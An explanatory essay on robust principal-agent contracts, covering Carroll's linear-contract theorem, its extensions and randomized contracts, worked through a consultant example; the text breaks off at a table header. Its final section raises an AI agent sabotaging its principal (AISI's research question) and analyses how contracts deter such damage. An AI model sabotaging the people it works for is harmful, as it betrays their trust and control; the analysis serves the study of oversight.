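Limited liability is the reason the client shares the output rather than selling all of it to the agent. Without it, she could sell him the entire output for a fixed fee of 75, as in the standard model. He would just break even by working, and she would get 75 whatever other actions he had. No contract could guarantee her more, because 75 is the whole surplus if he has no other actions. In the proof, limited liability stops the principal from reducing the constant β below zero. The minimum payment need not be zero. If the law required the client to pay at least 10, her best contract would be 10 plus a share of output.

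The guarantee also depends on costs not being negative, since an agent who enjoyed an action for its own sake might take it for less pay than *R(w)*.

Favorable tie-breaking matters least, but the theorem needs it in one case. Suppose the client knows that the consultant can also give her quick advice that costs him nothing and is worth 30 on average. Since √30 is about 5.48, and working gives only 5, her best contract pays him nothing and guarantees her 30. But without pay, he is indifferent between giving the advice and idling, and if he idled, she would get nothing. Offering him a 1% share would make him prefer giving the advice and guarantee her 29.70. A smaller share would bring her guarantee closer to 30, but no positive share would reach it.

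*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Russian school of control theory that uses the term "benevolence hypothesis" for the assumption that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. The school replaces this assumption with arbitrarily small bonuses. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) proves Carroll's theorem for an agent who breaks ties against the principal. The proof needs an extra assumption about the known actions, and the agent must still break ties in the principal's favor when the best contract pays nothing.

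### Earlier arguments for linear pay

Economists had looked for a theory of linear contracts long before 2015, since firms often use them while textbook models tend to recommend something more complicated. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, studied an agent who works over a period of time and has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that his dislike of a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. In the continuous-time version of their model, he controls the average rate at which a running total grows, while small random shocks push it up and down. The principal could make his pay depend on the total's entire history, but the optimal contract is a linear function of its final value.

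Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the optimality of linear contracts in their model partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which would let him exploit a complicated contract. A salesperson with a monthly target does this when she moves sales from one month to the next. Carroll thinks the result comes mainly from the model's stationary structure. Earlier gains and losses do not change the agent's attitude to risk, so the best incentives from any moment onward do not depend on what has happened so far, and each additional unit of output should earn the same pay. The principal in this model also has nothing to learn about what the agent can do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suspected that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, and that no traditional model with a prior could show this well. Carroll presents his theorem as an answer to that remark.

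Diamond's *Managerial Incentives* (1995), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1998, came closer to Carroll's argument. The manager is risk-neutral, has limited liability, and chooses both whether to exert effort and which of the strategies opened up by that effort to pursue. If effort were his only decision, the firm would do best to pay him only for the result with the highest likelihood ratio. But that contract would distort his choice of strategy. In Diamond's main example, a strategy can produce no profit, a medium profit or a large one. The manager's choice of strategy depends on the ratio of his pay for a medium profit to his pay for a large one. Expected profit is highest when this ratio equals the ratio of the two profits, as it does under linear pay.

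The firm therefore has to trade off the cost of motivating effort against the cost of bad choices. Diamond points out that a large company's profits may vary by billions, while a few million in expected pay is enough to make the manager work. As the cost of effort shrinks relative to profits, the best contract approaches a linear one. This result again requires a rich set of choices. With four possible outcomes and a manager who can change the odds in only one way, many nonlinear contracts lead him to the same strategy, so the firm can choose whichever one motivates effort for the least expected pay.

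Diamond's other result does not require the cost of effort to be small. He assumes that the manager, whether or not he exerts effort, can rearrange the odds in any way that keeps expected output the same, by taking fair gambles or buying fair insurance. A linear contract then costs the firm no more than any other contract that induces effort, but many other contracts cost the same. If the consultant could take fair gambles, he would respond to a bonus for an output of 200 by staking every result of 100 on a coin flip for 200 or nothing. Working would then produce 200 half the time, so a bonus of 50 would cover his cost of 25. The client would keep 75 on average, the same as with a 25% share.

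Carroll sees the same intuition in Diamond's model as in his own: an agent with enough freedom over the distribution of output can exploit any contract that does not tie his expected pay to the principal's expected profit. But Diamond's principal knows exactly which distributions the agent can produce, and the model relies on having only two effort levels and the same cost for all distributions with the same mean. Carroll allows any set of known actions, and the principal's uncertainty about the agent's other actions can make the linear contract the only optimum.

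The best share can depend on the kind of uncertainty even when the best contract is linear in each case. Dütting and colleagues describe a related result, in which a linear contract again gives the best guarantee to a principal who knows the cost and expected output of every action but not the odds of each output. In that case, the best share for the consultant's client to offer would be 25%, which would guarantee her 75, because his expected pay under a share depends only on expected output and she knows all his actions. The share in Carroll's contract is 25 percentage points higher only because her list of his actions may be incomplete.

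### Linear contracts in models with known actions

Many applied papers assume that the principal knows everything the agent can do, then allow only linear contracts because they simplify the mathematics. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice. The best linear contract for a known set of actions generally differs from the linear contract with the best guarantee.

A researcher who assumed the consultant had only the known actions would get a share of 25% instead of 50%, and would also be wrong about how a cautious client adjusts the share when circumstances change. In that model, the best share is *c*/*m*, the smallest that covers the cost of working. If the cost fell from 25 to 6.25, that share would fall from 25% to 6.25%, while the share with the best guarantee would fall only from 50% to 25%.

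## Assumptions that change the shape of the best contract

Carroll's theorem assumes the principal knows only that the unknown actions cannot have negative costs. Most clients know a little more. A client may know that good results always take effort, or she may have seen how earlier consultants responded to their contracts. Extra knowledge sometimes changes only the best share to offer the consultant, but it can also make a different kind of contract best.

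### A known minimum cost

In the basic model, the consultant might produce an average of 50 at no cost to himself, which Carroll concedes is unrealistic. He therefore adds a function *b*, where *b(m)* is the least an action with mean output *m* can cost. A linear contract is still best as long as *b* is convex, meaning that each extra unit of mean output adds at least as much to the minimum cost as the one before.

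Suppose the client knows that every action costs the consultant at least a tenth of its average output. He will then reject some actions that he would have taken if they cost him nothing, so a 50% share guarantees her 31.25 instead of 25. The best share falls to about 47%, which guarantees her 31.52.

The support-line argument needs only a small change. In the original version, on the graph of expected output and expected pay, the consultant accepts any point above a horizontal line at his rent from working. Here he accepts points above a curve that bends upward, because his pay must also cover the minimum cost. The acceptable points that would leave the client with less than her guarantee still form a convex set, so a straight line can separate them from the convex hull of the contract. That line becomes the improved contract.

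Carroll's second theorem also covers observed variables other than output. If the client can count the consultant's interviews and knows that interviews are costly, her best contract may add a fee per interview to his share of output. In general, pay is affine, meaning a constant plus a fixed rate per unit of each variable. The minimum cost can also depend on how risky the output is, since producing 100 every time may cost more than a gamble that averages 100. If the minimum cost depends on the average of squared output, squared output counts as another variable, and pay can be a curved function of output alone.

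### Uncertain lists, outside offers and menus

The client may not be sure which actions belong on her list. Suppose the consultant's work either costs him 25 and produces 100 on average, or costs him 36 and produces 121 on average. If she knew which, she would offer him 50% in the first case and about 55% in the second, and would be guaranteed 25 in both. Since she doesn't know, her guarantee depends on whichever version leaves the consultant the lower rent. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still best if any further action might be available alongside either version of the work. Here, the best share is about 52%, which guarantees her 24.89.

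The consultant may also have a better offer elsewhere. If he could earn 35 from another client, a 50% share is too low because it gives him a rent of only 25. Adding a retainer of 10 would make up the difference, but it would reduce the client's guarantee from 25 to 15. Raising his share to 60% also gives him 35, and it guarantees her 23.33. The larger share works better because it makes him more selective about unknown actions, while a retainer has no effect on what he does. Carroll's third theorem shows that a linear contract is always among the best under such a participation constraint.

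She might instead offer a menu of contracts, hoping that consultants with different abilities will choose different ones. Carroll's fourth theorem shows that a menu does not help if none of its contracts uses a lottery to set pay.

To see why, consider the contract that a consultant with only the known actions would pick from the menu. Suppose he also has a costless unknown action that pays him slightly more under that contract than his rent from working. No contract on the menu makes a known action worth more to him than that rent, so he takes the unknown action and picks whichever contract pays the most for it. The client therefore does no better than if she had offered the first contract alone.

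### Known averages and unknown odds

A linear contract is also best for a client who knows each action's cost and mean output but not the odds of each output, as Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018). *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a shorter proof. It compares any contract with the straight line through that contract's pay at the lowest and highest possible outputs, here 0 and 200. If every action produces only those two outputs, with odds that match its known mean, the contract and the line pay the same, so the consultant behaves the same way and the client earns the same profit. Expected pay along the line depends only on mean output, so the line earns her that profit whatever the odds, while the original contract may do worse under other odds. Removing any fixed payment from the line leaves a linear contract.

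The perverse contract pays 50 for an output of 100 and nothing for 200. If working produced 0 or 200 with equal probability, the consultant would earn nothing under this contract, so he would idle.

Zuo's main contribution is to extend the result to several tasks, where there is no pair of extreme outputs to draw a line through. The principal knows the average result on each task for every level of effort, and the agent's cost rises ever more steeply with effort. Given any contract, Zuo finds the most the agent could expect to earn at each level of effort under any odds with the right averages, then picks the effort at which this amount exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A flat surface can touch the graph of highest expected pay at that point and lie on or above it everywhere else, with a slope for each task equal to its marginal cost. If the principal uses this surface as the contract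 instead, the agent chooses that effort. Under at least one set of odds, the original contract leads to the same effort and profit. With the new contract, the principal earns that profit whatever the odds, so the original cannot guarantee her more. The best contract therefore pays a fixed rate for each task.

A principal who knows the odds of each output under each action can lose a lot by using a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen consider an agent who can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, she keeps 5/3. Under a linear contract she keeps at most 1, because the agent will not produce 3 for less than two-thirds of output. With *n* actions, the best contract can earn her up to *n* times as much as the best linear contract. This ratio also grows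 no faster than the logarithm of the range of mean outputs, or of the range of costs. A linear contract therefore does very badly only when the agent has many actions and both their mean outputs and their costs vary enormously.

### A floor under the unknown actions

The best contract may not be linear when the principal knows that unknown actions are reasonably productive. In Nemanja Antić's *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, the principal knows a distribution that bounds the output of any unknown action from below. The best contracts are then mixtures of debt and equity, according to the summary in *Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022). The principal keeps all output up to some level, and the two parties share the rest.

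To see why, suppose any method the client has not thought of always produces at least 20. No other share guarantees her more than the 50% share, which still guarantees only 25 because the consultant might have a costless method that produces 200 slightly more than a sixth of the time and 20 otherwise.

Now suppose she keeps the first 20 of output and pays him about 54% of anything above it. Working earns him a rent of about 21. He will choose an unknown method only if it earns him at least that much, and she also gets the first 20 in full, so her guarantee rises to about 37.80.

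In Carroll's proof, the best line starts from zero pay at an output of zero, because limited liability rules out negative pay. With the floor, the line has to cover only the outputs that an unknown method can produce, so it can start from zero pay at an output of 20. Paying for the first 20 would reward the consultant for output that every unknown method produces anyway.

### An agent who searches

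Carroll's consultant chooses one action and has to accept whatever it produces. Many agents can instead try one idea, look at the result and then try another. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, change only this feature of Carroll's model and find that debt now gives the best guarantee.

In this model, the agent has a set of projects, each with a cost and a distribution of prizes. He opens a project by paying its cost, and then learns its prize. He can open as many projects as he likes, in any order, and he gives one prize to the principal. She sees only that prize and knows only one of his projects. In the consultant example, the known project is his ordinary work, which costs 25 and yields 0, 100 or 200 with the usual probabilities. His other projects may have prizes of any size.

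The agent's decision to continue depends on what he already has. Each project has an index *r*, which solves

*c* = E[(*y* − *r*)<sup>+</sup>],

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Someone who already holds a prize of *r* is just indifferent between stopping and opening the project. The index of the consultant's work is 100, because with 100 in hand he would gain another 100 a quarter of the time, which is worth exactly the cost of 25. Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that the best way to search is to open projects in descending order of their indices, and to stop when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining index. A paid agent follows the same rule, with his pay in place of the prizes.

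No contract can guarantee the client more than 75, because that is the whole surplus if the work is the consultant's only project. Paying him a share guarantees her much less. Say she offers 50%, and he also has a free project that always yields slightly more than 66.67. He opens it first and can now collect about 33.33. Doing the work would raise his pay to 50 half the time and to 100 a quarter of the time. His expected gain is just under 25, which is less than the work costs him, so he stops. The client keeps about 33.33, and no other share guarantees her more.

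Suppose instead that she keeps the first 100 of any prize and he keeps the rest. If the work is his only project, he expects 25, which just covers his cost, and she expects 75. If he has other projects, he skips the work only if he already holds a prize that pays him something, which means it is worth more than 100 and she keeps 100. Otherwise he does the work (breaking the tie in her favor), and she again expects at least 75. This debt contract therefore guarantees her the whole 75.

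| Contract | Client's guarantee if the consultant acts once | Client's guarantee if he searches |
|---|---|---|
| 25% share | 0 | 0 |
| 50% share | 25 | 33.33 |
| Client keeps the first 100, consultant keeps the rest | 0 | 75 |

For the prizes that the work can produce, this debt contract pays the same as the bonus of 100 for an output of 200, which failed when the consultant could send an old report instead of working. A consultant who can search will read the old report first. One time in a hundred it fits, and the client keeps 100 of the 200. The other 99 times he sees that it is useless and does the work, so she expects 75.25, compared with 1 when he had to choose between the report and the work. The danger for her is now a safe, mediocre result that ends the search early, rather than a gamble that usually fails.

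Durandard and colleagues show that other contracts give the same guarantee. A contract is optimal exactly when expected pay for the known project equals its cost and the principal keeps at least the known surplus, or the whole prize if the prize is smaller. The client could keep the first 75 and give the consultant four-sevenths of the rest. She could also give him everything above 75, up to a maximum of 50. This capped contract pays 25 for a prize of 100 and 50 for a prize of 200, just as the 25% share does. But it guarantees her 75, while the share guarantees her nothing because it also pays for small prizes that the known project never produces.

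Further assumptions can single out one of these forms. If the agent can repeat a project as often as he likes, only the pure debt contract is optimal. It guarantees the client 100 because the agent keeps working until he finds a prize of at least that much. If the agent is risk-averse, the client should cap his pay. If the client can secretly divert part of the prize for her own benefit, she needs to keep a share of the amount above the debt, so that she gains more from reporting the prize honestly.

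The full-surplus guarantee depends on the principal knowing just one project. If she knows several, she usually cannot secure the full surplus, although the best contract still includes some debt.

### Data from past contracts

The principal may have records of how the agent responded to earlier contracts instead of a list of actions. In Antic and Georgiadis's model, she has offered *K* contracts and knows the distribution of output that followed each one. She does not know what any action costs or what else the agent could have done.

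If the client has tried only one contract, she gets her best guarantee by offering it again. Suppose the consultant chose to work under the 25% share. He would not have done so if he had the old report, so the client can count on 75 if she repeats the offer. A contract that pays less for the work might not cover his cost, which she does not know, and then he would idle. A contract that pays more might get her the same work at a higher price. Even a contract with the same expected pay could make some unknown action attractive if it divides the pay differently between outputs.

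Information about costs can change this advice. Suppose the agent worked under a 50% share, which left the client 50, and she then learned that the work costs him at most 4. A 20% share would now guarantee her 64.

With two or more past contracts, the best contract is a weighted average of those contracts and full ownership, under which the agent keeps all the output. A mixture of one past contract with full ownership amounts to paying the past contract plus a fixed fraction of the principal's remaining profit. In the case of two past contracts, that fraction is

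√(φ/π).

Here π is the profit she would make if the agent responded to one contract with the action he chose under the other. The two responses put an upper and a lower bound on the difference in cost between the two actions, and φ is the gap between these bounds. If φ is small, a little extra pay is enough to bring about the more profitable combination. But a mixture is not always worthwhile. If both past contracts are linear, repeating the more profitable one is always best.

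Antic and Georgiadis applied the method to an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received a dollar for taking part and was randomly assigned to one treatment. Seven treatments differed only in their financial incentives.

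| Incentive pay | Average points | Standard deviation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | 726 | 540 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 664 | 538 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | 649 | 558 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 626 | 562 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | 578 | 566 |
| 40 cents for at least 2,000 points | 2,136 | 576 | 545 |
| 80 cents for at least 2,000 points | 2,188 | 530 | 532 |

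They used each of the 127 subsets of these treatments as the principal's data. For the 21 pairs, they tried values of a point between 0.05 and 1 cent in steps of 0.001. For the 99 larger subsets, they used steps of 0.05 and a numerical search. In every case, repeating the most profitable contract in the subset gave the best guarantee, not a mixture.

They suggest that this may explain why firms rarely experiment with pay and why similar firms can settle on very different schemes. But such caution can reduce profit. In the same data, an employer who had tried only the treatment without incentive pay would keep it, although paying a cent per 1,000 points raised the average score by 362 points. If each point were worth 0.05 cents to the employer, this incentive would increase profit per participant from about 76 cents to 92.

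The exercise also assumes that all participants in a treatment chose the same action, and it ignores sampling error. Antic and Georgiadis expect that allowing for differences between participants would favor the old contracts even more, while allowing for sampling error might favor new ones.

### Choosing contracts in order to learn

A principal who hires repeatedly can choose today's contract partly for what she will learn from it. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, Liu (2022) studies a principal who hires a series of agents and starts with a list of known actions, as in Carroll's model. The principal sees which action each agent takes, including its cost and the probabilities of its outcomes, which Liu acknowledges is a strong assumption. What the principal learns depends on how the agents' action sets are related.

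If the agent's action sets in different periods are unrelated, the principal learns nothing from earlier choices and should offer Carroll's contract every time. If actions never disappear but new ones may appear, she adds each action she observes to her list of known actions, and a linear contract is best whatever she offered before.

The third possibility is that every agent has the same set of possible actions. Each choice then also rules out any action that the agent would have preferred. Suppose the client offered a 25% share and the first consultant took a shortcut that costs nothing and always produces 20. The shortcut gave him a rent of 5, so he cannot have had a free method that produces 50, which would have earned him 12.50. Using this inference, the client can offer the next consultant a share of about 44% and guarantee herself 41.27, whereas her best guarantee without it would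 still be 25.

In this third case, a nonlinear contract can be best, but only if an earlier contract was also nonlinear. Suppose the client had offered the bonus of 100 for an output of 200, and the first consultant had worked. The second consultant has the same actions, so repeating the bonus guarantees the client 75. No share of output would guarantee her more than 25, because the first consultant's choice does not rule out free methods that never produce 200.

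The bonus is still not a good first offer, because Liu proves that a linear contract is optimal in the first period and stays optimal as long as all earlier contracts were linear. The chance to learn therefore changes the size of the agent's share but not the shape of the contract. With two periods and one known action, the first share should be larger than Carroll's if new actions may appear, since a larger share makes it harder for valuable actions to stay hidden. It should be smaller if both agents have the same actions, because the principal may want to offer the first contract again and would then keep more of the output.

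### Teams and general conditions

When several people produce a joint output, each member's response to a contract depends on what the others do. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extends Carroll's approach to this setting, and linear contracts are again best. If every member receives a fixed share of the output, an action that raises expected output raises everyone's expected pay. But if one member receives a share and another receives a bonus for an exceptional result, the member with the bonus may gain from a gamble that lowers the other's expected pay.

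Agents paid a share of output are still tempted to rely on each other's effort. Suppose each of two consultants can add 50 to expected output at a cost of 12.50. Each needs a 25% share to make his own effort worthwhile, so the client gives up half of the output. A single consultant who did both parts at a total cost of 25 would need only a 25% share.

Zuo reaches a stronger conclusion about teams whose members know the average output for each combination of efforts but not the odds of each output level. If every member is essential and even one contract is not affine, nobody working is the only behavior that is an equilibrium under all possible odds. Requiring an equilibrium to hold under all possible odds is demanding, so such a team might still work under the odds it actually faces.

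Walton and Carroll's two conditions, richness and responsiveness, help explain when the best contract is still linear. Richness compares distributions with the same mean output, so a minimum cost that depends only on the mean does not violate it. An output floor of 20 does, because it rules out gambles that can produce nothing. Richness also fails when the agent searches, because he will not hand over a failed gamble while he has another project worth his effort.

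In Liu's model with a common set of actions, richness fails because earlier choices rule out some actions, but responsiveness still holds. Liu also reports a converse by Walton and Carroll, which shows that under a stronger form of richness, linear contracts are best only if responsiveness holds. A client who hires a whole firm therefore needs to know something about how its managers respond to incentives, even if she knows very little about what its staff can do.

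## Choosing the contract at random

Carroll's theorem compares single contracts. The client could instead draw the consultant's share at random and show him the result before he decides what to do. Her guarantee is then her expected profit, averaged over the draw, under the worst set of actions he might have. With the right lottery, it rises from 25 to about 38.

### Why a coin flip helps

The worst set of actions depends on the contract. A free action that produces just over 50 on average is the client's worst case under a 50% share, leaving her about 25. Under a 30% share, the same action would leave her about 35.

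Carroll expected randomizing to help because the principal's best guarantee is less than what she could always earn if she could fit the contract to the agent's available actions. He left finding the best lottery over contracts for future work.

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, confirmed the gain with a coin flip between the best share and a slightly smaller one. Suppose the client flips between 50% and 40%. The 50% share alone guarantees her 25, because the consultant might have a free action that produces 50. The 40% share alone guarantees only 22.50, because he might have a free action that produces just over 37.50. The coin flip guarantees 27.50. Her profit could fall to the average of the two separate guarantees, 23.75, only if the consultant had both actions and chose the worse one when his share is 40%. But he would choose the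 one that produces 50, because both are free and it pays him 20 instead of 15. Output is therefore 50 on either draw, and the client keeps 25 or 30, which average 27.50.

A costly action could lead the consultant to choose different actions on the two draws, but this would not hurt the client here. If the better action cost the consultant 5, it would have to produce 60 to attract him at 50%. At 40% he would then settle for a free action that produces 47.50. The client would keep 30 on one draw and 28.50 on the other, both more than 27.50.

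If the two shares are too far apart, a lottery can guarantee less than a single share. A coin flip between 50% and 30% guarantees 30, close to the most that any lottery over two shares can guarantee (about 30.57). But if the coin flip is between 50% and 20%, the consultant might have an action that costs about 16.67 and produces about 83.33. He would take it at 50% and do nothing at 20%, so the client would get about 20.83 on average, less than the 50% share guarantees without a lottery.

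Kambhampati's result holds whenever some best single contract has a positive share, and he extends it to risk-averse agents. The result depends on limited liability, because without that constraint the client could secure the whole known surplus by selling the output to the consultant.

### The best lottery

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) found the best possible lottery in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Their paper merges two independent 2024 papers, Peng and Tang's *Optimal Robust Contract Design* and Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra's *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*.

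They first show that the client can restrict herself to linear contracts. Given any lottery over finitely many contracts, she can replace each contract with a linear one, keep the probabilities, and guarantee herself at least as much.

In the proof, an imaginary opponent designs one action for each contract that might come up, to minimize the client's expected profit. Under the contract it is designed for, each action must give the consultant at least as much rent as any known action and any action designed for another contract. The client's profit and these constraints are linear in the probabilities and costs that the opponent chooses, so his problem is a linear program. Its dual assigns a weight to each constraint, and the dual's maximum equals the original minimum.

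For a single contract, the dual variables give Carroll's support line, and the client improves the contract by moving up to that line and dropping the constant. With several contracts, the line for one may depend on others that are not yet linear. This would block the argument only if the dependencies were circular. Suppose two equally likely contracts each tempted the consultant toward the action designed for the other. The opponent could swap the two actions, which would leave the total surplus unchanged but give more of it to the consultant and less to the client, so the original actions could not have been the client's worst case. Some contract can therefore always be made linear first, and the client can then work through the rest one at a time.

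It remains to choose the probabilities. For a given lottery, the client's guarantee is the minimum in the opponent's problem. Replacing that minimum with the maximum in its dual turns her whole problem into a single maximization. If the client can only offer shares in steps of 10%, the solution for the consultant is this lottery:

| Share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
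| Probability | 11.2% | 12.6% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 25.1% |

Each probability is inversely proportional to the fraction of output that the client keeps. She keeps 90% of output under the smallest share and 40% under the largest, so she draws the largest 2.25 times as often. An extra unit of output then adds the same amount, about 0.1004, to her expected profit whichever share it occurs under, so the opponent gains nothing by moving output from one share to another.

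He can only reduce total output, and the consultant's self-interest limits how far. When the share rises by 10 percentage points, the consultant's rent rises by at most a tenth of his expected output at the higher share, since he could have taken the same action at the lower share. His rent is at most zero at a share of zero, and it is at least 35 at a share of 60% because he can always work. His expected outputs under the six shares must therefore add up to at least 350, so the client's expected profit is at least 350 × 0.1004, or about 35.15.

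Smaller steps raise the guarantee further. In the limit, the client draws from a continuous range of shares. Write *R*(α) for the agent's best rent from the known actions under a share α. The best guarantee is the maximum over α of

*R*(α) / [−ln(1 − α)].

If the maximum occurs at a positive share α<sub>max</sub>, the client draws a share between zero and α<sub>max</sub>, and the probability that it is at most α is

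ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − α<sub>max</sub>).

When the principal knows one productive action, with mean output *m* and cost *c*, the guarantee equals *m*(1 − α<sub>max</sub>). Writing *g* for the fraction 1 − α<sub>max</sub>, the condition for the maximum becomes

*g*(1 − ln *g*) = 1 − *c*/*m*.

For the consultant, the right-hand side is 0.75, which gives *g* ≈ 0.3824. The client draws a share between zero and about 61.8% and guarantees herself about 38.24, compared with 25 from the 50% share. The average share is about 36%, but she offers more than 50% about 28% of the time.

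### What the client gives up

If the consultant can idle for free, the client's expected profit under this lottery always equals his rent at the top share divided by about 0.961. An unknown action changes her profit only if he would prefer it to working when his share is 61.8%.

| What the consultant can do | Client's profit, 50% share | Client's expected profit, best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Work or idle | 50 | 38.24 |
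| Also produce 20 for free | 50 | 38.24 |
| Also produce just over 50 for free | 25 | 38.24 |
| Also produce 80 for free | 40 | 51.40 |
| Also produce 400 at a cost of 60 | 200 | 194.57 |

If the consultant can only work or idle, the client earns almost 12 less from the lottery than from the 50% share, because about 30% of the draws offer him less than 25%, and he then idles. A client who thinks this case is by far the most likely has little reason to randomize, and for the same reason she might prefer a 25% share to the 50% share.

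A lottery can help even when the best single contract pays nothing. If the consultant can also give free advice worth 30 on average, paying nothing guarantees the client 30, but the same lottery as before guarantees 38.24. The consultant gains too, since he now almost always gets a positive share. If the advice were worth 40, no lottery would beat paying nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues show that randomizing always helps except when the expression for the best guarantee is already at its maximum as the share approaches zero.

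The relative gain has no upper limit. It grows as the cost of the known action approaches its output:

| Cost of work that produces 100 | Known surplus | Best single contract guarantees | Best lottery guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 81 | 86.20 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 38.24 |
| 81 | 19 | 1 | 4.68 |

When the cost is 81, the lottery more than quadruples the client's guarantee but raises it by less than 4. The proportional gain becomes very large only when there is hardly any surplus to share.

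### Why no lottery guarantees more

Kambhampati and colleagues prove that 38.24 is the limit by constructing a set of actions for which no contract earns the client more. In the consultant's case, the set runs from a free action that produces 38.24 to his ordinary work, which costs 25 and produces 100. Between these, output and cost rise together so that every share up to α<sub>max</sub> gives the client the same profit. If she pays nothing, he takes the free action and she keeps 38.24. If she offers 50%, he takes an action that costs about 11.73 and produces 76.48, and she again keeps 38.24.

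Nonlinear contracts do no better than linear ones. The set also contains versions of each action that are cheaper but sometimes produce nothing. For the consultant to turn these down, a nonlinear contract must pay him at least as much for his chosen action as the linear contract that leads to the same mean output.

The construction also shows that the lottery closes all of Carroll's gap. If the client could see the consultant's actions before writing a contract, she could always earn at least 38.24, because some contract in the lottery must do at least as well as the lottery's average. She could earn no more than that against the set of actions constructed here. A client who knows nothing about the unknown actions can therefore guarantee as much with a lottery as one who sees them all in advance.

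A menu cannot raise the guarantee either, even if the client draws the menu at random. Against this set, whichever contract the consultant picks earns the client at most 38.24. Carroll had left open whether menus of randomized contracts might help.

Kambhampati and colleagues also conclude that the client need not commit to the lottery. Against the worst-case set, every share she might draw earns her the same amount, so she has no reason to discard the result and choose another. But this holds only if she still has the original worst-case set in mind after the draw. If she draws 10% and works out the worst case afresh, she would want to switch, because 10% guarantees her nothing while 50% would guarantee her 25.

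### When the draw happens

The client gains from the lottery only if the consultant sees his share before he acts. If he had to act first, he would care only about his expected pay, because he is risk-neutral. The lottery would then be equivalent to always paying the average share, about 36%, which guarantees the client only about 19.

His set of actions must also be fixed before the draw. If it could depend on the result, each share would be paired with the worst set of actions for that share, and the lottery would guarantee the client only about 14.72. She would do better with the 50% share, and Carroll's single contract would again be optimal.

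Decision theorists disagree about which order a cautious person should assume. Howard Raiffa suggested in 1961 that randomizing could protect people against uncertainty to which they cannot assign probabilities. He was responding to Daniel Ellsberg, whose examples showed that many people avoid such uncertainty. Kota Saito (2015), whom Kambhampati cites, argues that a person might reasonably believe a lottery offers no protection. Whichever contract the lottery picks, the principal still does not know what the agent can do with it. Theorists have proposed axioms for both attitudes, and for people who are unsure of the order.

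Kambhampati and colleagues favor randomization when the uncertainty concerns something physical, such as which agent turns up or what methods exist. It seems reasonable to assume that a draw made just before the client presents the contract does not affect such facts. The assumption is persuasive in the consultant's case. He may look for a shortcut only after he sees his share, but any shortcut he could find was already among his possible actions, with the effort of finding it included in its cost. The assumption would fail if somebody else reacted to the draw, for example if a competitor learned the consultant's share and offered him a new way to profit from bad work.

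The client must also be willing to act on a draw that looks foolish by itself, such as a 5% share that will probably lead the consultant to idle. A firm that hires many consultants could avoid relying on luck by offering them different shares, in proportion to the lottery's probabilities. If the consultants all have the same unknown actions available, and the firm assigns the shares without regard to who they are, its average profit per consultant will be close to the lottery's expected profit. However, the firm would have to explain why it pays them differently for the same work.

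## When the unknown actions include sabotage

So far, the worst the consultant could do was produce nothing. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero, and Novikov's statement of the theorem includes the same restriction. Carroll also assumes that the agent gains nothing from any action except his pay. Neither assumption suits a consultant who could damage the client's systems or sell her plans to a rival. These actions are sabotage, because they leave the client worse off than if the consultant had done nothing.

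In the research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that Carroll's result relies on the agent having no action, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. AISI does not want to exclude such actions when the agent is an AI system, and asks what mechanism is best when the principal has to weigh the probability of harm against the agent's usefulness.

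Carroll answers part of the question himself. He says in a footnote that setting the lowest output at zero only shifts the principal's payoffs by a constant. Without that assumption, an optimal contract pays the agent a share of output above its lowest possible level. He also explains how to allow for private benefits, and when they become too large for his model. He gives no worked example of sabotage, so the numbers below come from applying his formulas to the consultant. They support AISI's concern about the guarantee, which soon falls to zero, but the best contract is still linear.

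### Why the client pays for zero output

Suppose the consultant can cause a loss of at most *L*, the damage bound, so output can be as low as −*L*. The client might keep the 50% share and pay nothing when output is negative. The consultant would then get half of every gain and bear none of the losses.

Suppose *L* is 44, and he can talk the client into a risky reorganization at no cost to himself. It yields 200 slightly more than a quarter of the time and loses 44 otherwise. He recommends it because he expects to earn slightly more than his rent of 25 from working. Expected output is about 17 and expected pay is about 25, so the client loses about 8 on average. A different share hardly helps, because she could still lose about 7.45 under the best contract of this kind.

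Carroll's proof shows how to improve this contract. The support line on the graph of pay against output runs from no pay at an output of −44 to pay of 100 at an output of 200. If the client offers this line as the contract, the consultant gets about 41% of the amount by which output exceeds −44, or about 18 when output is zero. A failed reorganization now costs him the 18 he would have earned by doing nothing. His rent from working also rises to about 34, so an unknown action has to pay him more before he will switch to it. The client's guarantee rises from −8 to 4.98.

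Paying the consultant for zero output is the principal's only deterrent against sabotage. His pay cannot fall below zero, so he loses money by doing damage only if she would have paid him something for doing no damage.

To find the best share, measure output from its lowest level. The shifted output, *y + L*, is never negative, so Carroll's theorem applies to it, and the best contract for inducing work pays

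α(*y + L*).

Working now has a mean shifted output of *m + L* and still costs *c*. The earlier formulas apply with *m + L* in place of *m*, except that the client's guarantee is smaller by the *L* that she never actually receives. The best share and its guarantee are

α = √(*c*/(*m* + *L*)) and *m* + *c* − 2√(*c*(*m* + *L*)).

For the consultant, *m* is 100 and *c* is 25.

| Damage bound *L* | Best share | Pay for zero output | Expected pay if he works | Client's profit if he works | Client's guarantee |
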